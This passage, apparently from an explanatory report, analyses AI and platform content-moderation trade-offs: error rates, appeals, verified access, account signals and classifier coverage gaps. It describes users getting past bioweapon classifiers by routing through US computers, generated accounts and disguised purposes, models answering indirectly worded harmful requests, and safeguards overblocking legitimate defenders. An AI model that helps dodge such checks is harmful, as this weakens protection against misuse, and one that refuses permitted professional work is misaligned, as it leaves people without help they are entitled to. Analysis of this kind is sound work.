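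That amounts to a precision of 80–90%, meaning that 10–20% of removals were mistakes. The false positive rate was much lower, because wrongly removed posts made up at most about 0.2% of all posts, but at Meta's size even 0.2% is a very large number of posts.

Meta kept automated scanning for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation, drugs and fraud. For less severe violations, it would wait for a user to report the post. It also required more confidence before its systems removed anything.

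In its integrity report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half since the previous quarter. Over the same period, the estimated share of Facebook views that were of bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and the share for violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Both increases are small in absolute terms, though the second is a relative rise of roughly 30–50%. Meta attributed both to more sharing of such content, and the rise in violent content also to its effort to make fewer mistakes.

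These are Meta's own figures, and they compare mistakes in one country with harmful content on all of Facebook, but they are still consistent with the usual trade-off. Waiting for reports also shifts work to users, because someone has to see an abusive post and report it before Meta acts on it.

### What does a published error rate count?

Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish transparency reports that describe their automated moderation tools and give indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. It doesn't set a formula for these indicators, though the choice matters a great deal.

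Suppose a platform's classifier removes 100,000 posts. Users appeal 5,000 of the removals and the platform restores 1,500 posts. Separately, the platform's staff check a random sample of 1,000 removals and find 120 mistakes. The platform could then report any of three error rates:

- 1.5%, the share of all removals that it reversed on appeal
- 30%, the share of appeals that succeeded
- 12%, the share of mistakes in the random sample

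The share of removals reversed on appeal is low mainly because most people never appeal. The share of appeals that succeed is high because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong. Reviewing a random sample of removals gives the best estimate of how many were mistakes, but the sample covers only posts that the classifier flagged, so it can't be used to calculate recall or the false positive rate. Published rates from two platforms are comparable only if both calculated them in the same way. Even then, a platform that removes only the most obvious violations will have a lower error rate than one that attempts harder cases.

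### Remedies and what they cost

Human review can correct a classifier's mistakes, but it takes time and somebody has to read the text. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic required all traffic on its most capable models, including traffic from business customers, to be stored for 30 days. Anthropic said the data would help it detect new attacks and find false positives. Customers with confidential data disliked this, and Anthropic has since designed a system in which they store the data themselves and, by default, also do any human review. That protects their privacy, but a company may judge its own employees' requests poorly.

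Appeals put the work of correcting a classifier's mistake on the person it harmed. They suit deleted posts and suspended accounts better than blocked questions, because someone defending a network during a cyberattack can't wait a day for an answer. The Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to complain about moderation decisions. It also bars platforms from deciding those complaints by automation alone, and human review makes appeals more meaningful but more expensive.

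Verified access separates professionals from everyone else before they ask anything. Campbell argues for building authorisation into the system so that it doesn't have to be inferred from the prompt. Anthropic has separate programmes for security work and the life sciences that give approved users the same model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* does something similar for select institutions, and OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

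Such programmes help the people they admit, but independent researchers, students and small laboratories are less likely to qualify. So far, only US organisations can use Claude Mythos 5.1. Verification confirms identity but not intent, and someone using a stolen or shared account can pass the check.

Operators can also look at how an account behaves. Anthropic says it uses account trust signals to reduce false positives on Claude Opus 5. Its classifiers also check files, search results and the model's stored memory, so a user can trigger one with text that someone else wrote.

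Account signals can also count against a user. Tom's Guide, relaying a report by *The New York Times*, wrote in *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* that Anthropic blocked several users in 2026 over possible biological-weapons research. One researcher reached Claude from an unsupported region through computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Users had also disguised the purpose of their work. One request concerned a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus and study how it spreads and escapes the immune system, which can be legitimate research.

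Anthropic doesn't know whether these researchers meant any harm. It couldn't tell from the text alone, so it acted because the subject was sensitive and the researchers had also tried to hide. But people also hide their location because a service isn't legally available in their country, and some may disguise a harmless project because a classifier has blocked it before. Strict classifiers can therefore cause some of the suspicious behaviour that account checks look for.

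### Traffic that no classifier checks

A classifier's recall applies only to the text it receives. If it catches 95% of the harmful text it receives, but a fifth of all harmful text never reaches it, it catches 76% of the total.

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 its biological-weapons classifiers didn't run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

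A setting meant for internal use caused this by switching off both blocking and logging. Nobody received alerts about suspicious conversations, and finding them later required searching the original transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic concluded that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of those vendors.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the people had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate safety testing. This is fairly reassuring, but the count depends on Sonnet 5's recall. The review also left out the models' answers, and it took place months after the conversations, too late to withdraw any answer.

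Other gaps come from the policy. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud and scams unless they involve malware or another link to hacking. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of the activities outside the cybersecurity classifiers' scope and that it doesn't consider others harmful. A company can also run a model with no classifier for a given harm. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had none that blocked cyberattacks.

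Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a guard. The only protection left is the model's own tendency to refuse, which is often weak even before further finetuning, and finetuning can remove it. Gemma, the open-weight model in Karne's study, answered more than half of the harmful requests when they were worded indirectly. *RefusalBench*, by Weidener and colleagues, included 15 prompts that every model should refuse, and three models failed to refuse even those.

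If a free, unguarded model can already find a software flaw, blocking the same request on Fable 5 does little to stop an attacker and still inconveniences defenders. For this reason, Anthropic tries to block only the vulnerability searches that other widely available models couldn't carry out. As those models improve, fewer requests should be worth blocking, unless Anthropic's own models improve as well.
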